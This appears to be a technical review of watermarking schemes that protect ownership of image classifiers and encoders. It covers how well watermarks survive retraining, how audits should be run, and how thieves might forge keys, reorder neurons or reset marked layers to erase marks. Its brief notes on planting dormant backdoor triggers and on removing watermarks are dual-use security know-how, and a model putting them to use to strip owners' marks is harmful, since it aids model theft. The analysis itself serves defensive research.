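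A high null score is harder to reach by chance. The score averaged 6.7% for patterns that the models did not carry, compared with at least 92.9% after recovery. Clean German photographs contain no pixels of 2,000 or −2,000, so there is no obvious reason why three passes through them would teach an unmarked network to ignore such pixels. An unmarked model would therefore probably fail the full test. This is a prediction, but checking it would take little compute.

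### Making the recovery repeatable

The authority in Li and colleagues' procedure needs the suspect model's weights. Ngo and colleagues suggest that an owner without them could fine-tune the model through the thief's service, if it lets customers do so. If the thief has changed the model's task, the service would also have to accept the old classes. The owner would have to trust that the service was retraining the suspect model, since a thief could secretly substitute another.

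Retraining uses the owner's data, so even when the auditor has the suspect model's weights, the model that passes the test differs from the one the thief deployed. An auditor should therefore keep an untouched copy of the suspect model and be able to repeat every step from it. This requires a record of the training images, the layers trained, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the random starting values of the new output layer.

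The parties should also agree beforehand when retraining will stop. In Ngo and colleagues' experiments, trigger accuracy sometimes swung widely during retraining, so an owner who chose the stopping point afterward could pick the highest score from 30 passes. Ngo and colleagues consider even a fluctuating score useful because they assume an unmarked model would never score highly, but they did not test that assumption.

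The auditor must also check that the owner's photographs are as clean as claimed, since an owner who slipped trigger images into them could plant the watermark during the recovery. Searching for extreme pixel values would expose Li and colleagues' pattern, but checking the labels is not enough in general. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a way to plant a trigger with correctly labelled images. Even if the photographs are clean, the auditor cannot be sure who planted a trigger that appears only after retraining. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes triggers that someone can plant in an image encoder and that stay dormant until a later user fine-tunes the model.

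Finally, the owner should have registered the signature before the dispute, because changing the timestamp yields a new pattern. Testing 1,000 patterns per model does not rule out that someone could find one that passes by trying a million.

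## Do watermarks written into the weights survive training on another task?

Replacing a model's head does not affect a weight watermark stored in the backbone, but training the backbone on a new task might. Uchida and colleagues found no errors in a 256-bit string after this kind of training. Researchers who later tested the same scheme on other networks and tasks found bit error rates from 0% to 45%; random guessing would give 50%.

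### How the owner writes and reads the bits

The convolutional layer that Uchida and colleagues marked for their transfer test has 64 filters, small blocks of weights that slide across the layer's input. Each filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The owner first averages the filters position by position to get 576 averages, w₁ to w₅₇₆. A thief who shuffles the filters and rearranges the next layer to match does not change these averages.

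The secret key is a matrix X of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, with one row for each bit and one column for each average. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each average by the matching number in row j and adds up the results:

pⱼ = Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ

The bit is 1 if this sum, called the projection, is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

To write the bits, the owner adds a penalty to the loss while training the model on its ordinary task:

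total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

penalty = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−pⱼ))

Here bⱼ is the bit the owner wants, and λ, which was 0.01 in these experiments, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers. The sigmoid function, which turns pⱼ into yⱼ, gives values near 1 for large positive projections and near 0 for large negative ones. The penalty therefore keeps pushing a projection away from zero even after the bit is correct, though more and more weakly. Training changes only the weights, not the key.

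A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has two filters of three weights each, (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, −0.3). Their average is w = (0.3, −0.1, −0.1). The owner wants to write the bits 1 and 0, and the two rows of the key are (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2). Before any marking,

p₁ = 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2

p₂ = 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2

Both bits read as 1, so the second is wrong. The slope of the penalty is Σⱼ (yⱼ − bⱼ)Xⱼ, which here is

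−0.45 × (1, 2, −1) + 0.55 × (1, −1, 2) = (0.10, −1.45, 1.55)

A step of 0.1 against this slope changes the averages to (0.29, 0.045, −0.255). The projections become 0.635 and −0.265, and the message now reads 1, 0.

If a thief's training then shifts the averages by (0.1, 0, 0.1), the two changes cancel in the first projection, which stays at 0.635. The second projection rises by 0.3, from −0.265 to 0.035, so its bit flips. A bit survives as long as the change in the weights doesn't move its projection across zero.

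Uchida and colleagues also tried writing the string into a finished network by adjusting its weights without training on the task. Getting every bit right this way raised the test error from 8.0% to 10.6%, while writing the string during training left it at 8.0%. The random key helps hide the mark by spreading every bit over all the averages. When each bit depended on a single average instead, many weights in the layer grew to about 2, which an attacker could notice.

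Uchida and colleagues avoided the often-discarded dense layers. A replacement layer starts from random weights, so the key would read random bits from it.

### From Caltech-101 to CIFAR-10

For the transfer test, they trained a wide residual network on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects in 101 categories, with an added penalty, the embedding loss, that wrote 256 bits into the first of the network's three main groups of layers. They then trained the network on CIFAR-10 without the penalty. The embedding loss rose from 0.00596 to 0.0156, but all 256 bits could still be read correctly. Retraining a CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10 raised the loss only from 0.00048 to 0.00087.

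The embedding loss indicates how far the projections were from zero, the point at which bits flip. The published losses must be averages per bit, although the formula is a sum, because each wrong bit adds at least 0.69 to the sum and an unmarked network with about 136 wrong bits had a loss of only 1.066. If all the projections were the same size, a loss of 0.00596 would put them 5.1 from zero, and a loss of 0.0156 would put them 4.2 from zero. Real projections vary, but the typical bit evidently kept most of its distance from zero.

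In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, an extended version of the paper, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) say they expected a change of dataset to alter the weights dramatically. They suggest that the watermark survived because of its position, since fine-tuning should change layers near the input less than layers near the output, and the structure of the early layers may not need to change for a new task. But they ran the transfer with only one marked layer, so they did not test this explanation.

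A new network trained from random weights to imitate a marked one reached 8.4% test error, but 54% of its watermark bits were wrong. This control shows that the key detects inherited weights rather than similar behaviour.

The Caltech-101 test is an odd model of theft because the thief had almost nothing to gain from stealing the model. The owner had only about 3,000 training photographs, 30 per category, while the thief had 50,000. Starting from an unmarked Caltech-101 model gave 7.9% error on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.0% from random weights. The test was still a demanding check of whether the watermark survives long retraining, since the paper's settings for all its experiments are 200 passes through the data in batches of 64, or about 156,000 updates for CIFAR-10.

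### Later tests of the same scheme

Li, Tondi and Barni (2020), in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network*, used the same architecture and also wrote 256 bits, but placed them in the last of the three groups. Further training on CIFAR-10 caused no errors. After 20 epochs of training on the German traffic signs, 41.8% of the bits were wrong.

To compare the scheme with their own, Tondi and colleagues then tested it on DenseNet-40, a 40-layer network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They marked a layer near the middle of the network. After ten passes through the new data, between 17.2% and 45.3% of the bits were wrong.

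Yao, Song and Jin (2025) obtained much better results in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*. They replaced the classifier of marked AlexNet and ResNet-18 models with a randomly initialized one and retrained every layer for 100 epochs. All 256 watermark bits survived the transfers from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and from Caltech-256 to Caltech-101. In the worst case, AlexNet transferred from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, 7.8% of the bits were wrong.

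| Test of Uchida and colleagues' scheme | Network | Marked layer | Bits | Retraining | Bits wrong after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Wide residual network | Early | 256 | 200 passes, learning rate from 0.1 | 0% |
| Li, Tondi and Barni | Wide residual network | Late | 256 | 20 passes, learning rate from 0.01 | 41.8% |
| Tondi and colleagues | DenseNet-40 | Middle | 128 to 1,024 | 10 passes | 17.2% to 45.3% |
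| Yao, Song and Jin | AlexNet, ResNet-18 | One layer | 256 | 100 passes, learning rate 0.001 | 0% to 7.8% |

Li, Tondi and Barni ran their test mainly to evaluate a successor that reads bits differently. It has many boundaries instead of a single one at zero, so the bit alternates between 0 and 1 as the projection p grows. With their settings, the bit is 1 wherever sin(10p) is positive, and it changes every π/10 ≈ 0.31. Training only has to move a projection to the nearest suitable interval, which leaves room for more bits. In a layer with 576 averages, the successor stored 1,200 bits without error, while the original scheme got 15.7% of them wrong.

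The narrow intervals probably also explain why the successor does so badly after a transfer. A projection in the middle of an interval has to drift only 0.16 to flip its bit, and a drift several times larger makes the bit random. Even shrinking all the weights by the same factor can move a projection into another interval, though it cannot change the projection's sign. The successor had 50.8% of its bits wrong after the transfer to traffic signs, and between 43.0% and 51.2% in the DenseNet tests.

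### Possible reasons for the conflict

The DenseNet-40 architecture may contribute to the errors but cannot fully explain them, because Li, Tondi and Barni found almost as many in the original architecture as Tondi and colleagues found in their worst case. In the DenseNet tests, between 1.6% and 14.2% of the bits were already wrong before any retraining, so the initial training had never written the string completely. Tondi and colleagues suggest that weights in a larger DenseNet change sign easily because they are so close to zero, and the same may apply here. The number of filters could also matter. If retraining moves 64 filters independently, averaging them cuts the drift by a factor of √64 = 8, but DenseNet layers usually have fewer filters, so averaging would reduce the drift less. Nobody has tested either idea by changing the architecture alone.

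The contrast between no errors in an early layer and 41.8% in a late one fits Nagai and colleagues' explanation. But the two experiments also differ in their datasets, learning rate and duration, and the late layer may have started with a weaker mark. When Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into each group of a CIFAR-10 model, the embedding loss was 0.00048 in the first group and 0.011 in the last, which correspond to projections of about 7.6 and 4.5. The published tests cannot separate the effect of depth from that of initial strength.

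Tondi and colleagues varied the payload, the number of bits in the watermark, while keeping the network and the transfer the same. Error rates were lowest with 128 bits, but 1,024 bits did better than 256 in one of the two transfers. Payload cannot explain the conflict between the first two rows of the table, since both tests used 256 bits. But it does affect how firmly training can embed the watermark. With a random key, the geometry allows about two bits per average before they can't all be satisfied together. Li, Tondi and Barni's results match this closely, with no errors for 1,024 bits in 576 averages but many for 1,200. The margins shrink well before that limit. In Uchida and colleagues' network, going from 256 to 1,024 bits in the same layer raised the embedding loss about 140-fold.

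The test with no errors had the highest stated learning rate and the longest retraining, so neither factor can explain by itself why the tests disagree. Learning rate does matter within a single set-up. When Yao, Song and Jin transferred ResNet-18 models while also writing a rival watermark into the marked layer, far more of the original bits were wrong at a learning rate of 0.005 than at 0.001. Duration has been tested less. Li, Tondi and Barni still found no errors after 120 training passes, but only when the task stayed the same.

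*RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) replaces the original scheme's key matrix with a small neural network trained to read the message. In tests that doubled the learning rate every ten passes, the bit error rate did not noticeably change at learning rates that left the model usable. Fine-tuning on a different dataset removed no more of the watermark, though the paper gives no figures for this. The neural network reader may partly explain these results, so they do not establish how the original scheme behaves.

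**The new task and the layers retrained.** In Yao, Song and Jin's experiments, watermark loss depended on the datasets even when the rest of the procedure stayed the same. ResNet-18 lost no watermark bits going from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, but lost 2.7% in the opposite direction. When they trained only the marked layer and the new classifier, the losses rose to 14.1% and 29.7%, probably because the marked layer had to change more when the other layers could not adapt. A thief would have little reason to train this way, since accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.5% to 50.0%.

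Li, Tondi and Barni changed the original scheme's formula for yⱼ to 1 / (1 + e^(−10pⱼ)), because the steeper curve reduced errors when they wrote many bits. A projection of 0.5 now gives the same yⱼ as a projection of 5 did before, so the penalty does less to push projections further from zero. The bits may all read correctly before the transfer but have much smaller margins. Tondi and colleagues followed that paper's training settings and may have used the same curve. This is a guess, but it would explain the results better than duration or learning rate does. Marking the same layer with each curve and putting both models through the same transfer would test it.

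### Reading a message and detecting a watermark

An owner can try to read the message in a damaged watermark string or only detect the watermark. Reading means recovering bits that the examiner does not know beforehand, such as a customer number that shows whose copy leaked. Detection means deciding whether the weights match a string the owner already has, and it tolerates many more errors.

In both of Tondi and colleagues' 128-bit tests, 22 bits (17.2%) were wrong after the transfer, so anyone reading the bits directly would get the wrong message. But an independent model would have 64 wrong bits on average, with a standard deviation of √128 / 2 ≈ 5.7. The 22 wrong bits are 7.4 standard deviations below that average, and the probability of getting 22 or fewer wrong bits by chance is about 10⁻¹⁴.

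| Transfer | Bits | Wrong before | Wrong after | Expected by chance | Standard deviations below chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs to CIFAR-10 | 128 | 4 | 22 | 64 | 7.4 |
| Traffic signs to CIFAR-10 | 256 | 17 | 116 | 128 | 1.5 |
| Traffic signs to CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 145 | 301 | 512 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-10 to traffic signs | 128 | 2 | 22 | 64 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 to traffic signs | 256 | 12 | 60 | 128 | 8.5 |
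| CIFAR-10 to traffic signs | 1,024 | 137 | 331 | 512 | 11.3 |

Five of the six watermarks are still easy to detect. The exception is the 256-bit string with 116 errors, which an unrelated model would match or beat about 7% of the time. The 1,024-bit strings have higher error rates than the 128-bit ones but provide stronger evidence because there are more bits to compare. In Li, Tondi and Barni's own test of the original scheme, 107 of 256 bits were wrong. An unrelated model would do at least that well about 0.5% of the time, so the result might justify an investigation but is weak proof of theft. None of the successor's results after a transfer is more than 1.6 standard deviations better than chance.

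These probabilities assume that the bits are independent when the owner applies the key to an unrelated model. This holds for a random normal key because, whatever the model's weights are, each row of the key gives a projection that is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the other rows. The owner can therefore calculate the false-positive rate without testing unmarked models, as long as the key was random and fixed before anyone looked at the suspect model.

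Someone who chooses the key afterwards can get any result. Setting a row of the key equal to the averages makes the projection a sum of squares, which is always positive, and reversing the signs makes it negative. Yao, Song and Jin forged keys by a similar method, and every bit of their invented watermarks matched. The calculation also does not apply to the reader in *RIGA*, which is a neural network trained to produce one particular message. It might get many bits right or wrong together on an unfamiliar model, so its error rate on independent models has to be measured experimentally.

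Yao, Song and Jin require 88.28% of a watermark's 256 bits to match, which an unrelated model would achieve with a probability of around 10⁻³⁸. All six DenseNet watermarks fail this threshold, including the five that are far from chance. Such a strict threshold makes sense against a forger who can try enormous numbers of keys, but an owner who registered a single key before the dispute does not need it.

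Even the message may be recoverable. Uchida and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to repair mistakes. A standard 127-bit code that corrects up to 23 errors can carry a 22-bit message, enough to number about four million customers, though 22 errors would be close to its limit. An owner who has kept a list of the issued strings can compare the extracted string against it and doesn't need a code. With a million customers and random 128-bit strings, the chance that any other customer's string would match as well as the true one, which has 22 errors, is about one in 100 million.

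## Can the marked weights be made to resist retraining?

In Uchida and colleagues' method, training determines which weights carry the watermark and how large they become, whereas Tondi, Costanzo and Barni set both before training starts. They reason that weights tend to change slowly, so a message spread over many large weights should survive a short retraining.

### Fixing the marked weights before training

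The owner's secret key is a list of positions in the network and a random number xⱼ for each position. Each bit gets S positions. The owner sets each of a bit's S weights to its xⱼ to write a 1, or to −xⱼ to write a 0, then keeps these weights fixed while training the rest of the network.

To read a bit, the owner multiplies each of its weights by the matching random number and adds up the results:

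r = Σⱼ xⱼwⱼ

The bit is 1 if r is zero or more, and 0 if r is negative. Before any retraining, r equals Σxⱼ² for a 1 and −Σxⱼ² for a 0, so every bit reads correctly. Uchida and colleagues' penalty does not guarantee this.

Suppose S = 3, the random numbers are (0.3, −0.1, 0.2) and the bit is 0. The owner sets the weights to (−0.3, 0.1, −0.2), which gives r = −0.14. A thief's training then changes them to (0.05, 0.12, −0.25). The first weight has changed sign, but r remains negative, at −0.047, so the bit is still 0. If the bit had depended on the first weight alone, it would have flipped.

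The marked weights are fixed only during the owner's training. A thief has no reason to keep them fixed, and the transfer experiments update every weight. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (Tondi, Costanzo and Barni, 2022), a revised version of the paper, mentions an earlier method that also fixed its marked weights but did not make them large. That watermark survived further training on the same task but not transfer to a new one.

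### Hiding large weights among ordinary ones

According to the revised version, accuracy puts little limit on the size of the marked weights. Networks have so many spare weights that an owner could write a long message into a few enormous ones without harming performance. But a thief would notice such large weights, and anyone who finds the marked positions can erase or overwrite the message without knowing the random numbers. The need for secrecy therefore limits the watermark's strength.

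To find the best disguise, Tondi and colleagues assume that a layer's ordinary weights follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. Its density is e^(−|w|/λ) / 2λ, where λ is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The marked weights must have a larger average size γ, but can otherwise follow any symmetric distribution f. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much evidence a marked weight gives, on average, that it did not come from the ordinary distribution:

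D = −h(f) + ln 2λ + γ/λ

Here h(f) is the entropy of f, a measure of how spread out it is. With λ and γ fixed, only the entropy can vary, so the hardest distribution to detect is the one with the highest entropy. Among symmetric distributions with average size γ, this is another Laplace distribution. The marked weights should therefore have the same pattern as the ordinary ones, only wider. Substituting its entropy, 1 + ln 2γ, gives

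D = C − 1 − ln C, where C = γ/λ

C is the watermark's strength. The divergence is 0 at C = 1, 0.09 at C = 1.5 and 0.31 at C = 2. At C = 2, about 8% of the marked weights are more than five times the average size of the ordinary weights, compared with 0.7% of the ordinary weights themselves.

Real weights fit the Laplace distribution only roughly. Tondi and colleagues measured divergences of 0.02 to 0.09 in three marked layers with C = 1, where a perfect fit would give zero.

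### Why spreading and strength reduce errors

Suppose retraining adds an independent random change eⱼ to each marked weight, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. For a bit that should read 1,

r = Σxⱼ² + Σxⱼeⱼ

The first sum is the signal, which grows in proportion to S. The second is noise with a standard deviation of τ√(Σxⱼ²), which grows only with √S because independent changes partly cancel. The bit flips when the noise is negative and larger than the signal. If the noise is normally distributed and S is large, the probability of this is about

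P ≈ Q(C√S × σ/τ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's ordinary weights and Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. Errors therefore fall as either S or C grows, and doubling the strength helps as much as quadrupling S.

Doubling C makes the marked weights easier to spot, and quadrupling S marks four times as many weights. In one network with small layers, writing 1,024 bits with S = 18 fixed between 33% and 70% of the weights in each of four layers, and the network's error on its own task rose from 0.55% to 4.4%. With S = 12 in two layers, the error was 1.0%.

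### Three transfers of ten passes each

That network was an XceptionNet that distinguished photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. Tondi and colleagues retrained it to distinguish cats from horses. They also moved DenseNet-169 models from German traffic signs (GTSRB) to CIFAR-10 and vice versa. Each retraining lasted ten passes over the training data.

| Transfer | Bits | S | Strength C | Bits wrong after transfer |
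|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake faces to cats and horses | 256 | 1 | 1 | 16.79% |
| Fake faces to cats and horses | 256 | 12 | 1 | 1.17% |
| Fake faces to cats and horses | 256 | 12 | 1.5 | 0% |
| Fake faces to cats and horses | 1,024 | 18 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Traffic signs to CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 14.16% |
| Traffic signs to CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 6 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Traffic signs to CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 20 | 1 | 0% |
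| CIFAR-10 to traffic signs | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 25.98% |
| CIFAR-10 to traffic signs | 1,024 | 25 | 1 | 1.17% |
| CIFAR-10 to traffic signs | 1,024 | 40 | 1 | 0.48% |
| CIFAR-10 to traffic signs | 1,024 | 25 | 2 | 0% |

Errors fall as S and C grow, but more slowly than the noise model predicts. In the transfer from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs, the 25.98% error rate at S = 1 would imply a drift τ of about 0.8σ. With that much independent, normally distributed drift, only about 2 bits in 100,000 should be wrong at S = 25, but 12 of the 1,024 bits were. Some weights probably move much further than others, or weights that carry the same bit move together. Fitting the model to the result at S = 25 instead gives a drift of about 1.9σ. The model then predicts 0.2% errors at S = 40, not far from the measured 0.48%, and less than one wrong bit at double strength.

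Spreading matters when the owner must read an unknown message, but an owner who only wants to detect the watermark hardly needs it. At S = 1, 266 of the 1,024 bits were wrong after the move to traffic signs. An independent model would get 512 wrong on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so the result is 15 standard deviations better than chance.

Moving a model from CIFAR-10 to traffic signs damaged the watermark much more than moving one the other way. With S = 6, the move to CIFAR-10 left one wrong bit in 1,024, while the move to traffic signs left five even with S = 40. The distance between the tasks is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain the difference. Training the traffic-sign models further on traffic signs also did more damage than moving them to CIFAR-10, with 9.66% of the bits wrong at S = 6. Training on traffic signs therefore seems to have damaged the watermark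 more, whatever the model had learned before. Tondi and colleagues had originally trained the two kinds of model with different settings, and if they kept those settings for retraining, the settings may be partly responsible.

The retraining stopped after ten passes because the loss was barely falling. A thief might train for longer, and other researchers use 100 or 200 passes for transfers. If the weights drifted like a random walk, ten times as many passes would multiply τ by √10, and the owner would need ten times the S for the same protection. At S = 250, 1,024 bits would take up 256,000 of the 303,104 weights in the two marked DenseNet layers. This estimate is pessimistic, since weights usually settle as training converges, but ten passes are too few to rule it out.

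The thief also gained little from these transfers. The retrained face detectors misclassified 5.1% to 8.9% of the cats and horses, compared with 3.3% for the baseline model. On CIFAR-10, the former traffic-sign models had 22% to 29% error, compared with 20% for the baseline.

The comparison with Uchida and colleagues' scheme is not quite fair either, because Tondi and colleagues ran the older scheme in DenseNet-40 and took their own results from the much larger DenseNet-169.

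### Frequencies that training barely changes

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, look for a property of the weights that training does not change. Each convolutional filter they consider has a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each input channel. If a channel has the same value everywhere, all nine weights multiply that value, so they receive the same gradient. A training step then adds the same amount to each weight, so the differences between them stay the same.

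A row of three weights shows how to measure those differences. Define

F = w₀ + w₁ω + w₂ω², where ω = e^(2πi/3)

Multiplying by the complex number ω rotates a number by a third of a full turn, so 1 + ω + ω² = 0. Adding the same amount a to all three weights therefore changes F by a(1 + ω + ω²) = 0.

Tang and colleagues' theorem extends this to whole feature maps, the grids of values that pass between layers. A Fourier transform splits a map into waves with vertical and horizontal frequencies (u, v), and a matching transform splits the filter. The theorem gives the change in each filter component after one step of gradient descent. This change is a sum over the input's waves, in which a wave with vertical frequency u′ has a coefficient proportional to

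sin(3(u − u′)π/M) / sin((u − u′)π/M)

where M is the height of the map. There is a similar factor for the horizontal direction. For a constant input, only the term with u′ = 0 remains, and it vanishes when u is M/3 or 2M/3. In this ideal case, those components never change.

The exact result assumes plain gradient descent, a filter that moves one position at a time, a map whose edges wrap around and, most importantly, a constant input. Real features vary, so Tang and colleagues pass them through a filter that keeps only the lowest frequencies. They then claim only that the components stay approximately stable, and they don't limit how much small changes can add up over thousands of steps.

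The approximation can be rough. On a 9 × 9 map, the slowest vertical wave affects the component at u = 3 with a coefficient of sin 120° / sin 40° ≈ 1.35, out of a maximum of 3. The component is stable only if that wave is weak or the gradients it produces mostly cancel out.

Removing detail from the features could reduce accuracy, so Tang and colleagues put 256 marked filters in a side branch connected to the backbone. The watermark does not encode a message. The owner tests a suspect model by pairing its filters with the originals and counting how many of the chosen frequency components still point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.995).

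They trained models on CIFAR-100 and then retrained them on two other datasets:

| New task | Network | Accuracy without a watermark | Accuracy with the watermark | Components that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 88.90% | 89.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.03% | 94.12% | 100% |
| Caltech-101 | AlexNet | 70.02% | 72.11% | 100% |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-18 | 76.80% | 79.98% | 100% |

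The baselines are unmarked networks, so the comparison shows that the watermark did not make the models less useful, but it does not show that the watermark lasts longer than others. Transferring from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 is also a fairly easy test, since Uchida and colleagues' scheme lost no bits when Yao, Song and Jin retrained the whole network for the same transfer.

The theorem applies to both the owner's training and the thief's. If the components barely change in either, the watermark must be close to the side branch's random starting values. Two developers who used the same design and random seed could then get nearly the same watermark, so the owner should keep the seed secret.

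### NeuralMark's hashed filter

Yao, Song and Jin tested Uchida and colleagues' scheme as a rival to their own, NeuralMark, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. NeuralMark keeps the training penalty but applies it to a secret selection of weights:

1. The owner generates a random key and passes it through a hash function, which turns it into 256 bits. Any change to the key changes the bits unpredictably.
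2. The owner lists the weights of one layer, repeats the 256 bits alongside the list, and keeps only the weights next to a 1. Doing this four times leaves about one weight in sixteen.
3. The owner averages the remaining weights in groups and trains the network until the key reads the same 256 bits from those averages.

A suspect model passes the ownership check if at least 88.28% of the bits match and the hash of the key gives the owner's bits. The second condition blocks a forger who adjusts a key until it fits the weights, because changing the key also changes the bits that must match. Forged watermarks matched about 49% of the bits.

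The selection also protects against a thief who writes a second watermark, because the thief's key would use only about one in sixteen of the owner's weights. It does not protect against ordinary retraining, which can change every weight in the layer. Yao, Song and Jin rely on the averaging to resist retraining, and it helps for the same reason as a larger S.

NeuralMark was tested with the same two networks and 100-pass transfers as Uchida and colleagues' scheme, in both directions between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and between Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. According to the longer version of the NeuralMark paper, it lost no bits in any of the eight tests that retrained the whole network. It also lost none in the eight that retrained only the marked layer and the new head, where the three rival schemes' lowest match rates were 70%, 72% and 82%.

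A perfect score doesn't reveal how close the bits came to flipping. The tests in which a thief also writes a second watermark are more informative, because they include higher learning rates. In the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the results were:

| Learning rate | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | NeuralMark bits that match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% |
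| 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% |
| 0.1 | 75.2% | 50.78% |

Yao, Song and Jin dismiss the last attack because it ruins the model. But they tested no rates between 0.01 and 0.1, and the match rate falls from a clear pass to chance over that range. A thief might find a rate in between that makes the watermark fail with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

Nobody has directly compared NeuralMark with Tondi and colleagues' scheme. NeuralMark survived ten times as many retraining passes, but the test used a 256-bit watermark and fairly similar tasks.

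### Eight ImageNet models with nothing planted

Mori and Kawamura (2025), in *Robustness evaluation against fine-tuning in associative watermarking method for CNN*, leave the weights unchanged. They take 144 values from the weights of an early convolutional layer and record whether each is above or below the median. A separate associative memory, a simple network that retrieves stored patterns, links this record to a random 500-bit watermark. Because the owner adds nothing to the model, the method is a form of fingerprinting, though they call it watermarking.

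They applied the method to eight ImageNet models with different architectures, gave each a 100-class output layer and trained it on CIFAR-100 for 100 passes. In every model, some of the 144 values crossed the median, and more did so at higher learning rates, but the memory still returned all 500 bits correctly every time. This test simulates theft more realistically than most of the others, because ImageNet is far larger than the thief's dataset.

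The perfect score is weak evidence, however. If the memory stores only one model, with record η and watermark ξ, its output for a suspect model with record y is

outputᵢ = sign(ξᵢ × Σₖ ηₖyₖ)

where each entry is +1 or −1. The sum is the number of entries that agree minus the number that disagree. If just 73 of the 144 agree, the memory returns the whole watermark without error, and an unrelated model has almost an even chance of reaching 73. Mori and Kawamura stored eight models, which makes the output less predictable, but they also used a second memory that pulls the output towards a stored watermark. An unrelated model could therefore still produce a perfect match with one of the eight. They did not test any unrelated models.

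The number of matching entries is better evidence. An independent model should match about 72 entries by chance, with a standard deviation of 6 if the entries are independent. A derived model in which 30 entries had changed would match 114, which is 7 standard deviations above chance.

### A thief who looks for the watermark

Tondi and colleagues leave attacks by people who know about the watermark to future work. One such attack would be to reset the marked layers to random values and retrain. In DenseNet-169, the two marked layers hold at most a few percent of the network's weights, and resetting them would erase every bit of the watermark. The resulting loss of accuracy is unknown.

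Tang and colleagues' side branch is easier to find because it is a visible addition to the network. To deter tampering, they train the model to assign every picture to a made-up extra class if someone disturbs the branch. When they overwrote the branch in a CIFAR-100 model based on ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 41.2%. But they tested this only on the original task. A thief who changes the task throws away the head that contains the extra class, and could delete the branch before training a new head.

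A thief can also reorder a layer's filters, and the next layer's inputs to match, without changing what the network computes. Tondi and colleagues' scheme and NeuralMark locate weights by position, so their keys would then pick out the wrong ones. Reordering the marked layer's own filters does not change Uchida and colleagues' averages, but reordering the preceding layer's filters does, because it shuffles the marked layer's inputs. Tang and colleagues pair filters before comparing them, and still detected their watermark after randomly reordering the filters in the side branch. However, reordering the backbone layer that feeds the branch would scramble the entries of each frequency component, which their pairing does not correct.

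In *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) undo neuron reordering by returning the neurons to the order they had when the owner wrote the watermark. A stronger attack also inserts dummy neurons and rescales the weights. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) probe the network to find the dummies, then restore a consistent layout across all connected layers, and they report 100% recovery.

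This attack leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but a transfer changes them, so the 100% figure may not hold for a model that the thief has both rearranged and retrained. Matching filters should still be possible if retraining has not moved them too far. If the weights drifted independently by twice their standard deviation, a filter's cosine similarity to its original would be about 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The similarity between unrelated filters with 1,120 weights, as in one of the marked DenseNet layers, would typically differ from zero by only 0.03. The owner would first have to restore the order of the preceding layers so that the compared weights correspond.

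Realignment doesn't help if the thief discards the marked layers. Tondi and colleagues mark middle to late layers, including the last block of XceptionNet, but a thief may keep only the earlier, more general ones. The owner could put a second copy of the message in an early layer, though it has less room. The early layer that Uchida and colleagues marked has 36,864 weights. At 25 weights per bit (S = 25), a 1,024-bit message would take 69% of them and a 128-bit message would take 9%.

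## Can an encoder be recognised through a classifier that someone else built on it?

When a thief rents out a classifier built on a stolen encoder, the owner has to find the watermark in the classifier's answers. But the owner can't plant a particular answer beforehand without knowing whether the thief will classify animals, traffic signs or film reviews.

Most encoder watermarks therefore fix the features and leave the label open. The owner picks a secret pattern, such as a small square in the corner of a picture, and trains the encoder to give nearly the same features to every picture that carries it. If these stamped pictures all have features close to one vector φ*, a linear head gives class c a score close to

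w_c·φ* + b_c

for each of them, and the same class wins nearly every time. The owner can't predict which class that will be, because the thief trains the head on ordinary pictures, whose features lie elsewhere. One head might answer "deer" and another "no entry". What gives the encoder away is the agreement, since a small square is no reason for ten different kinds of object to get the same answer.

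This test requires less of the encoder than a trigger set does. The class assigned to the stamped pictures can change any number of times, as long as they all still receive the same one. Retraining that shifts all their features by the same amount preserves this agreement, and only changes that scatter the features weaken it.

### How SSL-WM plants the pattern and looks for it

Lv, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SSL-WM*, train the encoder on the sum of two losses:

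total loss = utility loss + λ × watermark loss

The utility loss is whatever objective the encoder would have had anyway. SimCLR, a common method for unlabelled pictures, makes two altered versions of each picture by cropping, blurring or flipping it. It then trains the encoder to give the two versions similar features and to give different pictures different ones. The watermark loss is

−Σ cos(e(xᵢ with p), e(xⱼ with p)), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

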